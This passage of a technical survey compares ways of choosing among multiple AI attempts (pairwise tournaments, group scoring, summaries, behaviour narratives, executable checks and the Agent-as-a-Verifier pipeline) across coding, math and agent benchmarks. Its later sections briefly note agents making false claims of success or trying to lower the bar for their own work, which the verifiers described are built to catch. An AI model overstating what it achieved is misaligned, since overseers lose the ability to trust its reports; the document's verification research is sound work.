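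The pivots also have easier opponents. With three pivots, each pivot meets all 15 other attempts, most of them weaker, while each non-pivot meets only the three pivots and at most two others. The final average doesn't adjust for this, so the winner will probably be a pivot. A correct attempt that does badly in its two ring matches may therefore have little chance of winning. Using more pivots reduces this risk but requires more comparisons.

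### Random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues propose SCORPIO, a groupwise scoring method that doesn't use a tournament. It shuffles the pool, divides it into groups of four, and has the judge score all four attempts in a group in one call. It repeats this for several rounds with new groups, then averages each attempt's scores and submits the attempt with the highest average.

With N attempts, groups of K and M rounds, the method makes MN/K calls. For 16 attempts in groups of four, each round takes four calls, so eight rounds take 32. V1 also makes 32 calls at two comparisons per attempt, but this method gives each attempt eight scores instead of four. Each call contains twice as many attempts, so the judge has about twice as much to read.

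An attempt may get a high score because the rest of its group is weak. Reshuffling the groups each round averages out this luck and also varies each attempt's position in the prompt. Any two of the 16 attempts have a one-in-five chance of sharing a group in a given round. The method can't correct a mistake that the judge repeats in almost every group.

Researchers disagree about whether choosing which attempts to compare works better than pairing them at random. Singh and colleagues report that V1's pairing beat random pairing by 76.3% to 72.5% on 131 contest programming problems, a difference of about five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues, using the same model and benchmark but larger pools, found that random groups made the rankings more consistent for the same money, while V1's pairing led to fewer systematic errors. The final accuracies were similar. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that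 close matches are harder to judge, so their results vary more between runs.

### What the schedules cost

The number of calls is only part of the cost, because some schedules have to wait for one round to finish before the next can start. For 16 attempts, with one judgement per comparison:

| Schedule | Judge calls | Judgements per attempt | Rounds that must run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 120 | 15 | 1 |
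| Ten random opponents each | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| Pivot tournament, three pivots | 52–54 | 15 for pivots, 3–5 for others | 2 |
| V1, two comparisons per attempt | 32 | about 4 | 4 |
| SCORPIO, eight rounds of groups of four | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Knockout | 15 | 1–4 | 4 |

Judging each pair more than once multiplies the number of calls. Kwok and colleagues use 24 judgements per pair for selection, at which rate a round robin would take 2,880 calls and the pivot tournament about 1,300.

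Kwok and colleagues compared several schedules on pools of 20 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. V1 with one comparison per attempt solved 64.6% of tasks, the pivot tournament solved 66.2% with three pivots and 67.1% with nine, and the round robin solved 67.4%. The highest and lowest results differ by 2.8 points, or between two and three of the 89 tasks. A single attempt solved 52.6%, so V1 achieved about four-fifths of the round robin's gain with about a ninth as many comparisons.

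The choice of schedule hardly matters for small pools. With five attempts, as in most of Kwok and colleagues' tests, a round robin takes ten comparisons, and a pivot tournament with three pivots covers at least nine of those pairs. With a pool that small, an operator can compare every pair and use any remaining budget to repeat comparisons with the order swapped.

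## Does pairwise judging beat separate scoring in direct tests?

Pairwise judging usually beats separate scoring, but most of the tests also gave the pairwise judge more calls or asked it a different kind of question. The gain could therefore come from seeing a rival attempt, from the form of the judge's answer, or from judging each attempt several times. If repeated judging explains the gain, an operator could get it by repeating the separate scores, without running a tournament.

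### Patches for real software

Singh and colleagues, who designed the V1 tournament, ran the most direct test on agent work. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, using a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. The same model then scored the patches from 1 to 10, separately or in pairs. Either way, it saw only the issue and the patches, not the repository, any test results or the record of the agent's work.

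| Patch submitted | Issues solved | Out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The first one written | 26.3% | 79 |
| Highest separate score | 28.3% | 85 |
| Winner of the V1 tournament | 33.3% | 100 |

Separate scoring was barely better than submitting the first patch, and pairwise judging solved 15 more issues than separate scoring. Whether luck could explain those 15 depends on how many issues only one of the two methods solved, which the totals don't show. If pairwise judging alone solved 30 issues and separate scoring alone solved 15, the chance of coin flips producing a split at least that uneven would be about 4%. If those counts were 45 and 30, the chance would be about 11%.

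The paper's examples show differences that a side-by-side view can expose. One issue in Django, a web framework, concerned an error message that gave the wrong format for durations. The patch that scored highest when judged separately added a help text but left the message wrong, while the tournament winner corrected it. In another case, two patches for the plotting library Matplotlib added the same `if` statement, but one didn't indent the line below it. The missing indent makes the file invalid Python, so running it would have exposed the mistake without any judge.

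The rankings for these examples also suggest that separate scoring had a problem with ties. For the duration issue, it ranked the patches 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 4, 2, which is almost numerical order. This would happen if most patches had the same score and the program broke ties by patch number. In all three examples where only pairwise judging succeeded, the correct patch could have been tied for first place, so the judge may have failed to tell the patches apart rather than preferred a wrong one. Scoring each patch several times, or using the probabilities behind the scores, might have fixed part of this without comparing patches.

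Pairwise judging also made mistakes that separate scoring avoided. For a Django issue about combining database conditions, separate scoring selected a small, correct change, while the pairwise tournament selected a longer patch that touched two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complicated patch can look more thorough next to a simple one.

### Contest programming and mathematics

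Singh and colleagues ran more tests on contest problems, with 16 solutions per problem. The table shows how many points V1 gained over separate scoring with two open models:

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 165 programming problems | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, 279 programming problems | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest | +10.0 | +6.7 |

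The programming results are stronger evidence, because the HMMT set has only 30 problems. Its gains of 10 and 6.7 points are differences of three and two problems.

The tournament helped most on hard problems. On LiveCodeBench v6's hard problems, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 40.2% of single attempts, and the tournament raised this to 63.9%. The gain was 15.4 points on medium problems, and on easy ones a single attempt already succeeded 99.3% of the time. These figures compare the tournament with a single attempt, not with separate scoring. They mainly reflect how much room for improvement each difficulty level left, so they don't show that comparison has a special advantage on hard problems.

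Two examples from LiveCodeBench show how separate scoring went wrong. On one problem, four of 16 solutions were correct, but the judge gave 12 of them full marks, so a random choice among those 12 would be right at most a third of the time. The program submitted one that was too slow for large inputs. On the other problem, the judge gave a wrong solution 10 out of 10 and the only correct one 8, so ties don't explain that failure. The tournament chose a correct solution on both problems.

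### How much judging each method received

In these tests, the separate scorer judged each solution once, while V1 made between one and three comparisons per solution in the pool. With 16 solutions, separate scoring took 16 calls and V1 took 48 at its largest budget. Because each of those 48 calls compared two solutions, the judge read each solution six times on average. V1's tournament therefore had more chances to average out random errors and break ties.

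Singh and colleagues did run a comparison at an equal total number of calls, counting the calls that wrote the solutions:

- Separate scoring used 32 calls to write 32 solutions and 32 more to score each of them once.
- V1 used 16 calls to write 16 solutions and 48 to compare them.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, separate scoring solved about 33% of the programming problems and V1 about 45%. Within a budget of 64 calls, it worked better to write fewer solutions and judge them more. But the separate scorer judged each solution only once, and it had twice as many wrong solutions to which it might give full marks. The test doesn't show how the scorer would have done if it had judged 16 solutions three times each.

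Pairwise judging also did better when the model was trained as a judge. Singh and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge them, with the same training settings and the same reward for accurate scores. One copy learned to score solutions separately and the other in pairs. On LiveCodeBench v5, the copy trained on pairs reached 53.9% and the other 47.4%. The pairwise copy also led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 points on CodeContests. But the test was again uneven, because the pairwise copy made 32 comparisons to choose among 16 solutions, while the other copy scored each solution once.

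Another test compared the methods at equal running time on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, using a system that repeatedly merges groups of four solutions into new ones. After every two rounds of merging, a judge reduced the pool from 16 solutions to the best eight. With pairwise judging, accuracy reached 90% early and eventually 93.3%. With separate scoring, accuracy rose more slowly than with pairwise judging or no judging. This is better evidence for pairwise judging in mathematics, though the contest has only 30 problems.

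### Repeated scores at equal cost

Buvanesh and colleagues tested separate scoring more fairly, by scoring each solution several times and averaging the results. They compared this with V1 and with their own method, SCORPIO, in which the judge scores random groups of four solutions. Each method had a budget equal to the dollar cost of scoring every solution separately three times, counting all the text the judge read and wrote.

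The test used pools of 128 solutions from two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, and each model judged its own solutions. The tasks were HMMT problems, 100 logic and reasoning puzzles, and the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench v6. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

In mathematics and puzzles, groups of four reached a best accuracy 2 to 7 points higher than the stronger of the other two methods, and matched that method's best result at 17% to 41% lower cost. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached about the same peak accuracy, but with GPT-OSS-20B, groups of four matched the other methods' best result at 18% lower cost.

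The LiveCodeBench result suggests that much of V1's advantage in programming came from judging each solution more often. Separate scoring matched pairwise judging when it could also repeat its judgements. Both studies used GPT-OSS-20B and drew on the same series of programming problems, but they aren't exactly comparable because Buvanesh and colleagues used pools of 128 solutions instead of 16.

Judging solutions together reduced ranking errors on LiveCodeBench. When Buvanesh and colleagues varied the group size, separate scoring produced more systematic errors than joint scoring on both mathematics and programming. But as with AUROC, a better ranking of the whole pool doesn't always mean a better first choice.

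Nobody has repeated this equal-cost test on agent tasks. Buvanesh and colleagues applied SCORPIO to eight attempts per task by Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but they reported no results for separate scoring or pairwise judging on that benchmark. In Kwok and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tests, the judge always saw two attempts at once, so the results can't show how separate scoring compares. The five-point gain on SWE-bench Lite is therefore the best direct evidence on software agents, and part of it probably comes from the extra judging.

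### What a rival solution can reveal

An HMMT problem shows how seeing other solutions can correct an error that repeated scoring can't. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations for positive numbers x, y and z. Two sets of numbers satisfy the equations, one with a product of 576 and the other 1/576. A solver who assumes all three numbers are greater than 1 finds only the first.

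GPT-OSS-20B made this mistake often. Of its 128 solutions, 45 gave the correct answer of 1/576 and 67 gave the same wrong answer, so majority voting would have failed. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model judge one of the wrong solutions 20 times on its own and 20 times in random groups of four. The solution averaged 9.95 out of 10 when judged alone, with 19 perfect scores, and 2.60 when judged in groups, with 17 scores of 1 or 2. In the group judgment that they print, three solutions gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The judge identified the conflict, checked whether the numbers could be less than 1, and then found the faulty assumption.

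More separate scores would not have helped, because the judge made the same mistake nearly every time. It needed to see the other answer. The chance of that depends on the group size:

$$P(\text{at least one correct rival}) = 1 - \binom{82}{K-1} \Big/ \binom{127}{K-1}$$

where K is the number of solutions in the group and 82 of the other 127 solutions are wrong. In a pair, a wrong solution meets a correct one 35% of the time. In a group of four, the chance is 73%. This may be one reason why groups did well in mathematics. Solutions there end in short answers, so a disagreement is easy to see and gives the judge something specific to check. Two programs can look quite different and both be correct, or look nearly the same and differ in one important line. A rival program may therefore offer a weaker clue.

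If every solution in the group contains the same mistake, comparing them gives no such clue. For agents, the useful difference may be in what each attempt checked, as in the `query-optimize` example.

### Approvals, preferences and narrower questions

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested whether a judge does better by comparing two solutions than by approving or rejecting each one separately. The judge considers one aspect of a solution at a time, such as its logic, use of domain knowledge or handling of edge cases. In the separate version, the judge makes five such checks on each solution, approving or rejecting it each time, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In the pairwise version, the judge makes the same five checks on two solutions, preferring one or abstaining each time, and the majority decides each match in a knockout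 tournament.

Guan and Du chose among eight solutions from each of three models on two mathematics contests, an expert-level multiple-choice exam and two chess tasks. They included no programming or agent tasks. The pairwise version did better than separate scoring in all 15 combinations of model and task. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference in the ten combinations involving Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and seven of the intervals excluded zero. In a separate test in which small models judged their own solutions, the pairwise version did better in all ten combinations.

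The pairwise procedure also required more judging. A knockout with eight solutions has seven matches, and the judge considers each match from five angles and in both orders, which makes 70 calls, compared with 40 for separate scoring. Each pairwise call includes two solutions, so the judge reads 140 solutions instead of 40. Separate scoring adds up five approvals, which allows only six totals, from zero to five, so at least two of the eight solutions must tie. The comparison shows that the whole pairwise procedure beats adding up approvals, but not that it would beat a finer separate score.

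Another version of the test separates the value of comparison from the value of asking specific questions. In each match, the judge votes five times on which solution is better, without considering any particular aspect. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2's solutions, judged by GPT-5-mini.

| Task | Five specific approvals | Five general comparisons | Five specific comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
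| AIME mathematics | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT mathematics | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Expert multiple-choice questions | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Completing a legal chess move | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Choosing a strong chess move (in pawns) | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

General comparisons did worse than separate approvals on every task, even though the judge made more calls and saw solutions side by side. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they did worse on four of the five tasks. Asking specific questions therefore mattered more than comparing solutions in this study, and the best results needed both. An operator who switches from a detailed checklist to asking "which is better?" could choose worse solutions.

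This agrees with Landesberg's results on chatbot answers, where comparing every pair also led to worse selections than separate scores.

### General-purpose and web agents

Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among attempts by general-purpose agents. In separate scoring, the agent's model judged each of its attempts as correct or incorrect. In pairwise judging, it compared two attempts, kept the better one and compared that with the next, so four attempts required three comparisons. The table averages the results for five models, each making four attempts per task. The search tasks come from two web-browsing benchmarks, and the coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

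| Measure | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 19.1% | 16.8% |
| Separate verdicts (scored differently) | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Pairwise comparison | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Majority voting | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| At least one correct attempt | 29.7% | 30.0% |

Pairwise comparison recovered about half of the headroom in search and nearly two-thirds in coding, with only three calls per task. But we can't tell from these figures whether it beat separate judging. The score for separate verdicts measures how well the model recognised its correct attempts, and approving wrong ones doesn't appear to lower it. A model that approved every attempt could therefore score well without being able to choose among them.

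Majority voting beat pairwise comparison for all five models in both domains, by 0.3 to 2.4 points, with both methods scored the same way. In another test on coding and tool use, with up to 16 attempts per task, pairwise comparison still trailed voting but improved faster as the number of attempts grew. For searches that end in a short fact, voting is a low-compute alternative that any judge should have to beat.

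For web agents, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, describe a more cautious form of pairwise choice. During training, the system builds up a bank of yes/no questions about the agent's behaviour on particular web pages. It keeps a question only if the answers agree well enough with scores from a stronger judge. After training, the system no longer needs that judge, and it chooses between attempts as follows:

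1. The agent makes one attempt by always taking its most likely next step, and then makes a more varied retry.
2. The agent's base model answers the relevant questions for each page that the attempts visited.
3. The model reads the answers, the actions and the final pages, and votes for the original attempt, the retry or a tie. It does this an odd number of times.
4. The system switches to the retry only if more than half of the votes favour it. Otherwise it keeps the original.

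With more than two attempts, the system compares the current choice with each retry in turn. The rule makes sense if the original attempt is usually the better one. Its effect on the success rate is

$$\Delta = a\,s_a - b\,s_b$$

where a is the share of tasks on which only the retry succeeds and b is the share on which only the original does. The system switches with probability s_a in the first case and s_b in the second. Suppose a is 8%, b is 12%, and a single vote favours the retry 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. One vote then raises the success rate by 2.4 points. With three independent votes, the chances of switching become 65% and 10%, and the gain rises to 3.9 points.

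The gains from selection were modest. On the Reddit tasks in VisualWebArena, a benchmark for web agents that work with images, choosing among four attempts raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 47.1% to 50.0%, or about six more tasks out of 210. Gemma 4, a smaller model, solved one more task with selection between two attempts. On another benchmark, WebArena Infinity, training and selection together raised Gemma 4 from 61.8% to 74.6%, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to training. These results compare the rule with making one attempt, so they don't show whether separate scores based on the same questions would do as well.

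### Pairs, groups of four or the whole pool

Researchers disagree about how many attempts a judge should see at once. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that pairs work best in Recursive Tournament Voting, its method for coding agents. Buvanesh and colleagues prefer groups of four. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results when a model sees all the candidates together. It compares this only with voting and separate scoring, so the result favours joint judging but doesn't show that a full list beats a tournament of pairs.

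Buvanesh and colleagues tested groups of one, two, four and eight solutions on HMMT and LiveCodeBench. Larger groups made the rankings more consistent for the same money, because each call covered more solutions and left room for more rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, groups of eight led to more systematic errors than smaller groups, possibly because the judge had too many programs to follow at once. Groups of four were a compromise between consistency and systematic error.

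They also compared groups of four with Kwok and colleagues' pivot tournament, which uses pairs. With 128 solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, the groups' best accuracy on HMMT was 8 points higher than the tournament's. On LiveCodeBench, the groups matched the tournament's accuracy at two-thirds of the cost. The pairwise judge used one criterion instead of the three that Kwok and colleagues normally use, so these results may understate the tournament's performance.

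The length of the attempts probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a judge writes 5,000 tokens of analysis per call, whatever the group size, and reads each of 16 attempts once:

| Length of each attempt | Total tokens in pairs | Total tokens in fours | Saving | Attempt text in one call of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 56,000 | 36,000 | 36% | 4,000 |
| 50,000 tokens | 840,000 | 820,000 | 2% | 200,000 |

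With short solutions, most of the compute goes to the judge's own writing, and larger groups halve the amount it writes. With long agent logs, most of it goes to reading. Larger groups hardly change the total amount of reading, but they make each call much longer and harder to follow. The compute savings that Buvanesh and colleagues found with short solutions may therefore largely disappear for full agent logs, and pairs are the safer choice there until someone tests both with equal compute. If the judge reads only patches or short summaries, groups of four become attractive again.

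## What should the judge read or check in a long agent run?

An agent's log can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and much of it is irrelevant to whether the task succeeded. A judge can read the whole log, read a summary of it, read only the final change, such as a patch, or inspect and run what the agent left behind.

In `query-optimize`, the final query doesn't show whether the agent checked its output. The full log does, but only in a few of its many lines. A summary helps only if it mentions which database the agent used for the check. A judge with access to the environment could run the old and new queries on the real database and compare the results. That would take about five minutes, and the judge wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account.

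### Comparing summaries instead of full logs

Recursive Tournament Voting is a knockout in which the judge reads only summaries. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, run it in three steps:

1. The agent makes 16 independent attempts.
2. The same model turns each log into a structured summary of what the agent thought the problem was, what it decided, how far it got and what went wrong.
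3. The summaries meet in a knockout, and the model votes eight times on each match.

The tournament takes 15 matches and 120 votes. Kim and colleagues ran it on full logs and on summaries, using attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Summaries led to better choices in all four combinations of model and benchmark. They helped most in the last round, when the remaining attempts are hardest to tell apart.

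Summaries leave out repeated output and dead ends, which probably makes the important differences easier to see. But a summary can also drop a decisive detail or repeat a false statement by the agent, and a judge that reads only the summary cannot notice. This may be one reason the judges did better on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench. When one attempt in a pair was correct and the other wrong, they chose the correct one in 78% to 82% of Terminal-Bench matches but only 61% to 67% of SWE-bench matches. Kim and colleagues suggest that terminal logs contain command outputs that show success fairly directly, while SWE-bench patches can differ in subtle ways that a summary only partly conveys.

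### How much of the gain comes from selection

The best-known results of this work come from combining selection with a second round of attempts. The first tournament stops when four summaries remain. The agent then uses those summaries to guide 16 new attempts in fresh containers, and a second tournament picks one of the new attempts as the final result.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Average refined attempt | Refined attempt that wins the tournament | At least one refined attempt correct |
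|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus, SWE-bench Verified | 70.9% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.9% | 52.5% | 59.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 67.4% | 74.0% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 62.5% |

For Opus, the final tournament accounts for 1.6 of the 6.7 points gained on SWE-bench and 6.6 of the 12.1 points gained on Terminal-Bench. These figures understate the value of selection, because a tournament also chose the four summaries used in the new attempts. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of that choice separately with Sonnet on 100 SWE-bench tasks. The success rate rose from 69.9% to 75.1% when the new attempts used four random summaries, and to 78.1% when they used four selected ones.

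Selection looks even more important when it is applied directly to the first set of attempts. A single tournament among Sonnet's original 16 attempts reached 73.6% on SWE-bench and 54.6% on Terminal-Bench. The second set of 16 attempts and the second tournament added only about two points to each score.

Refinement also carries selection errors forward. Opus solved 85.4% of SWE-bench tasks at least once in its original 16 attempts, but only 81.2% in the refined ones. When none of the four selected summaries came from a correct attempt, its new attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time. Many of those tasks were too hard for it, but on others the first tournament had eliminated the correct attempts.

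### Describing what changed on the screen

Computer-use agents operate a graphical desktop, so their logs are mostly screenshots. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent, Agent S3, and a selector, Behavior Judge. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes the selector under its earlier name, Behavior Best-of-N.

A model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes down what changed. For mouse actions, the system marks the pointer's position and adds an enlarged view of the area around it. This helps the model notice, for example, that a click missed the Save button although the agent carried on as if it had saved the file. The notes from each attempt form a *behaviour narrative*. The judge reads all the narratives together, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks one attempt.

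Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. GPT-5 Mini made ten attempts at each task.

| What the judge received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (average single attempt) | 49.8% |
| One attempt at a time, scored from 1 to 5 (adapted from WebJudge) | 50.4% |
| A summary of each attempt in three to six sentences | 55.0% |
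| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Behaviour narratives | 60.2% |

The judge's picks solved about 12 more tasks when it read narratives than when it read captions, which describe each screenshot on its own and leave the judge to work out what the action did. The screenshot version was at a disadvantage because the judge could take only 50 images in total, or five per attempt. The short summaries did no better than screenshots, so a short summary is useful only if it records what the judge needs to check.

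The WebJudge result doesn't isolate the effect of comparing attempts with each other, though the researchers conclude from it that a judge has to do so. The WebJudge version also used different evidence and a five-point scale, with ties broken at random.

Another test compared showing the judge all the narratives at once with a series of pairwise comparisons. Showing them all at once did better for every number of attempts from two to five, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. But with two attempts, both methods make a single comparison of the same pair, and the gap was still 2.0 points, so differences of about that size may be noise. Showing all the narratives at once at least did no harm here, probably because they are much shorter than full logs.

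With ten attempts by the larger GPT-5, selection raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. On the 159 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the judge chose a correct one 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark. The researchers then reviewed the judge's apparent mistakes by hand and found that many of the chosen attempts were valid solutions that the benchmark's scripts didn't recognise, which raised the figure to 92.8%. They didn't review the apparent successes, and doing so might have lowered the figure again.

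Eight of the 12 remaining mistakes came from errors in the narratives. In one case, the model overlooked a minus sign and reported that the agent had changed a photo's colour vibrancy to 17, when the agent had changed it to −17. The other four mistakes involved attempts where the agent handed part of the work to a coding tool. When the tool did everything in one step, the narrative was very short, and the judge preferred attempts with more on-screen activity, even if that activity had undone correct work.

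A better judge helped more than better narratives. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, solved 33.3% of tasks in a single attempt and 40.9% when it also wrote the narratives and judged them. Using GPT-5 only for the narratives raised this to 44.7%, using it only as the judge raised it to 49.4%, and using it for both raised it to 51.5%.

### Judging only the final patch

A patch is usually far shorter than the log of the run that produced it, and it contains everything the project would adopt. Judging only the patch also hides the agent's claims of success from the judge. But it removes useful evidence such as test output, and the critic in R2E-Gym did worse when it read only the patch.

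*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually strong result for choosing among patches. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, made eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Yes/no critics discarded patches that looked wrong, and a judge compared the rest in pairs. The selected patches solved 76.4% of tasks, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for a perfect selector. The method therefore achieved about 78% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given.

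The selector missed a correct patch on only 13 tasks, while on 105 tasks none of the eight patches was correct. The 78% is approximate because the single-attempt rate comes from a separate run rather than the average of the eight attempts. Most of the gain required few votes per pair, with one vote reaching 75.5% and three reaching 76.2%.

The method recovered much less of the headroom on other SWE-bench pools, such as 24% with attempts by Qwen3.6-27B. Sunkaraneni and colleagues then gave the judge information from the repository, without changing the patches. Pairwise accuracy, with ties counted as half, rose from 54% to 59%. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, which is 13 more tasks and brings the recovered headroom to 40%. Each judgement took considerably longer, but the judge could see the code around the patch, which is often necessary to assess a one-line edit.

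The paper includes a short proof that extra attempts can't replace such information. Suppose there are ten possible patches, exactly one of which is wrong, and the agent produces all ten equally often. The frequencies will be the same whichever patch is wrong, however many attempts the agent makes, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a test, a type check or a reviewer who knows the code.

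On GSM-Plus, a set of math word problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues also compared pairwise judging with critics alone. Pairwise judging recovered 77% to 80% of the headroom with two, four and eight solutions. The critics recovered a smaller share as the number of solutions grew, while the rate of ties for the top score rose from 56% to 93%.

### Running programs where they disagree

If two programs are different, a judge can look for an input on which they give different outputs and run both. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, do this for contest programming problems. Their selector works as follows:

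1. A model writes some test inputs, and the system runs every program on them.
2. Programs that give the same outputs form a group.
3. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each, and the model writes new inputs meant to tell them apart.
4. The system runs both programs on these inputs. The model sees the actual outputs and decides which program is better.
5. The system submits a random program from the group with the most wins.

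To write an ordinary test, the model has to predict the correct output, and a wrong prediction can cause a correct program to be rejected. With S\*, the model only has to recognise which of two actual outputs is right. S\* also focuses on inputs for which the programs give different outputs, whereas many of the generated tests in R2E-Gym gave the same result for correct and incorrect patches.

Li, Cao and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight programs on LiveCodeBench. In every case, the system first discarded programs that failed the problem's public example tests.

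| Model that wrote the programs | S\* | Pairwise judge | Generated tests | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.5% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.3% | 55.5% | 57.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 69.7% | 68.6% | 65.9% | 64.3% |

S\* came first with all four models, but it led the next-best method by only 0.5 to 2.2 points, and the researchers ran each experiment once. They conclude that generated tests don't help, based on a printed average of 53.1%, but the four results in their table average 55.3%, which is 1.5 points better than random choice.

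*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* extends the same idea with a verifier that studies how the candidate programs behave and revises its inputs over several steps. The paper reports improvements of up to 10–15% over existing methods on five contest benchmarks.

Contest programs suit this approach because each one reads an input and prints an output. Some bug fixes can be compared the same way. For the SymPy bug, a judge could call `kernS` with the same text under two patches and compare the results. CodeMonkeys already does something much like this on real repositories in its last step, where a model writes tests to distinguish between three patches. A distinguishing input is harder to find when the task is to set up a server or recover a damaged database.

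### Reading the final state

A customer service agent changes records such as bookings and refunds, and the conversation may not show what those records now contain. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the judge read the records too. The agent's own model writes a small set of judging prompts from the service's public rules. After each attempt, the system runs read-only queries on the relevant records and adds the results to those prompts.

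If the first attempt fails the judges' review, the agent tries again with feedback. The system keeps the first attempt unless the second passes or scores clearly higher. With GPT-5.5, this raised the success rate from 70.2% to 76.3% on telecom tasks and from 81.6% to 83.3% on retail tasks. On AppWorld tasks, where the agent writes code to operate apps, the rate fell from 90.5% to 89.9%. The gains come from both selection and better second attempts, since the agent had feedback on the first. Asgari and colleagues didn't test the judges without access to the records, so the effect of the records is unknown.

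Access to the records didn't make the judges accurate, either. They passed only 6% of airline tasks, although the agent had succeeded on 66%. Such strict judging does little harm if a rejection only leads to a second attempt, but an operator who needs a yes/no answer would have almost nothing to submit.

### Agent-as-a-Verifier: from claims to verdicts

The most thorough approach so far gives the judge tools and has it check the finished work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide the job among six roles, each a separate set of calls to a language model. An ordinary program coordinates them and computes the verdict, so no model can simply declare an attempt correct. The procedure has five steps:

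1. **Claims.** One model turns the log and final message into a graph of claims. Some claims record what a particular command did, some are the agent's own assertions, and the last one is that the task is complete. The model does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence what the system checks.
2. **Required checks.** Another model lists the conditions that each claim must meet. For the final claim, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the attempt, so an agent can't lower the standard by announcing, for example, that passing the provided tests is enough.
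3. **Criticism.** A critic looks for gaps in the list, and the system repairs it over up to four rounds.
4. **Evidence.** For each condition, one model proposes a way to check it, another carries out the check in the attempt's final environment, and a third reviews whether the result settles the matter.
5. **Verdict.** The coordinating program combines the reviewed results.

The critic's task has a precise form. If the conditions for a claim c are φ₁ to φₙ, they should together guarantee it:

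$$\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n \Rightarrow c$$

The critic tries to describe a case where every condition holds but the claim is false, which would mean a condition is missing. It also looks for a case where the claim is true but a condition fails, which would mean the list is too strict.

The verdict on the final claim decides an attempt's rank. From best to worst, the possible verdicts are:

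| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds, with conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every check that could run succeeded, but some could not run |
| Unverified | A check didn't finish properly, or the only evidence is the agent's log |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the attempt breaks a mandatory condition |

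A crash or a missing result never counts as a pass. A faulty step in the agent's reasoning doesn't count against the finished work, because the conditions for the final claim don't depend on that reasoning.

### How it compares with scoring the log

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the system on five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They took the attempts from data released by Kwok and colleagues, which contained logs but not the final environments, and rebuilt the environments by rerunning the logged commands in the official containers. All five attempts were correct on 50 tasks and all five were wrong on three, so selection could make a difference only on the remaining 36.

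| Selector | Correct on the 36 mixed tasks | Correct on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues' method, GPT-5.6 Luna as judge | 24 | 74 |
| Kwok and colleagues' method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | about 28 | about 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna in every role | 30 | 80 |
| Perfect selector | 36 | 86 |

The six-task lead with the same model is encouraging, but Luna's score probabilities aren't available, so the rival method had to use plain written scores and lost one of its main advantages. Kwok and colleagues' own published DeepSeek result does use the probabilities, and the lead over it is only about two tasks, which could easily be chance.

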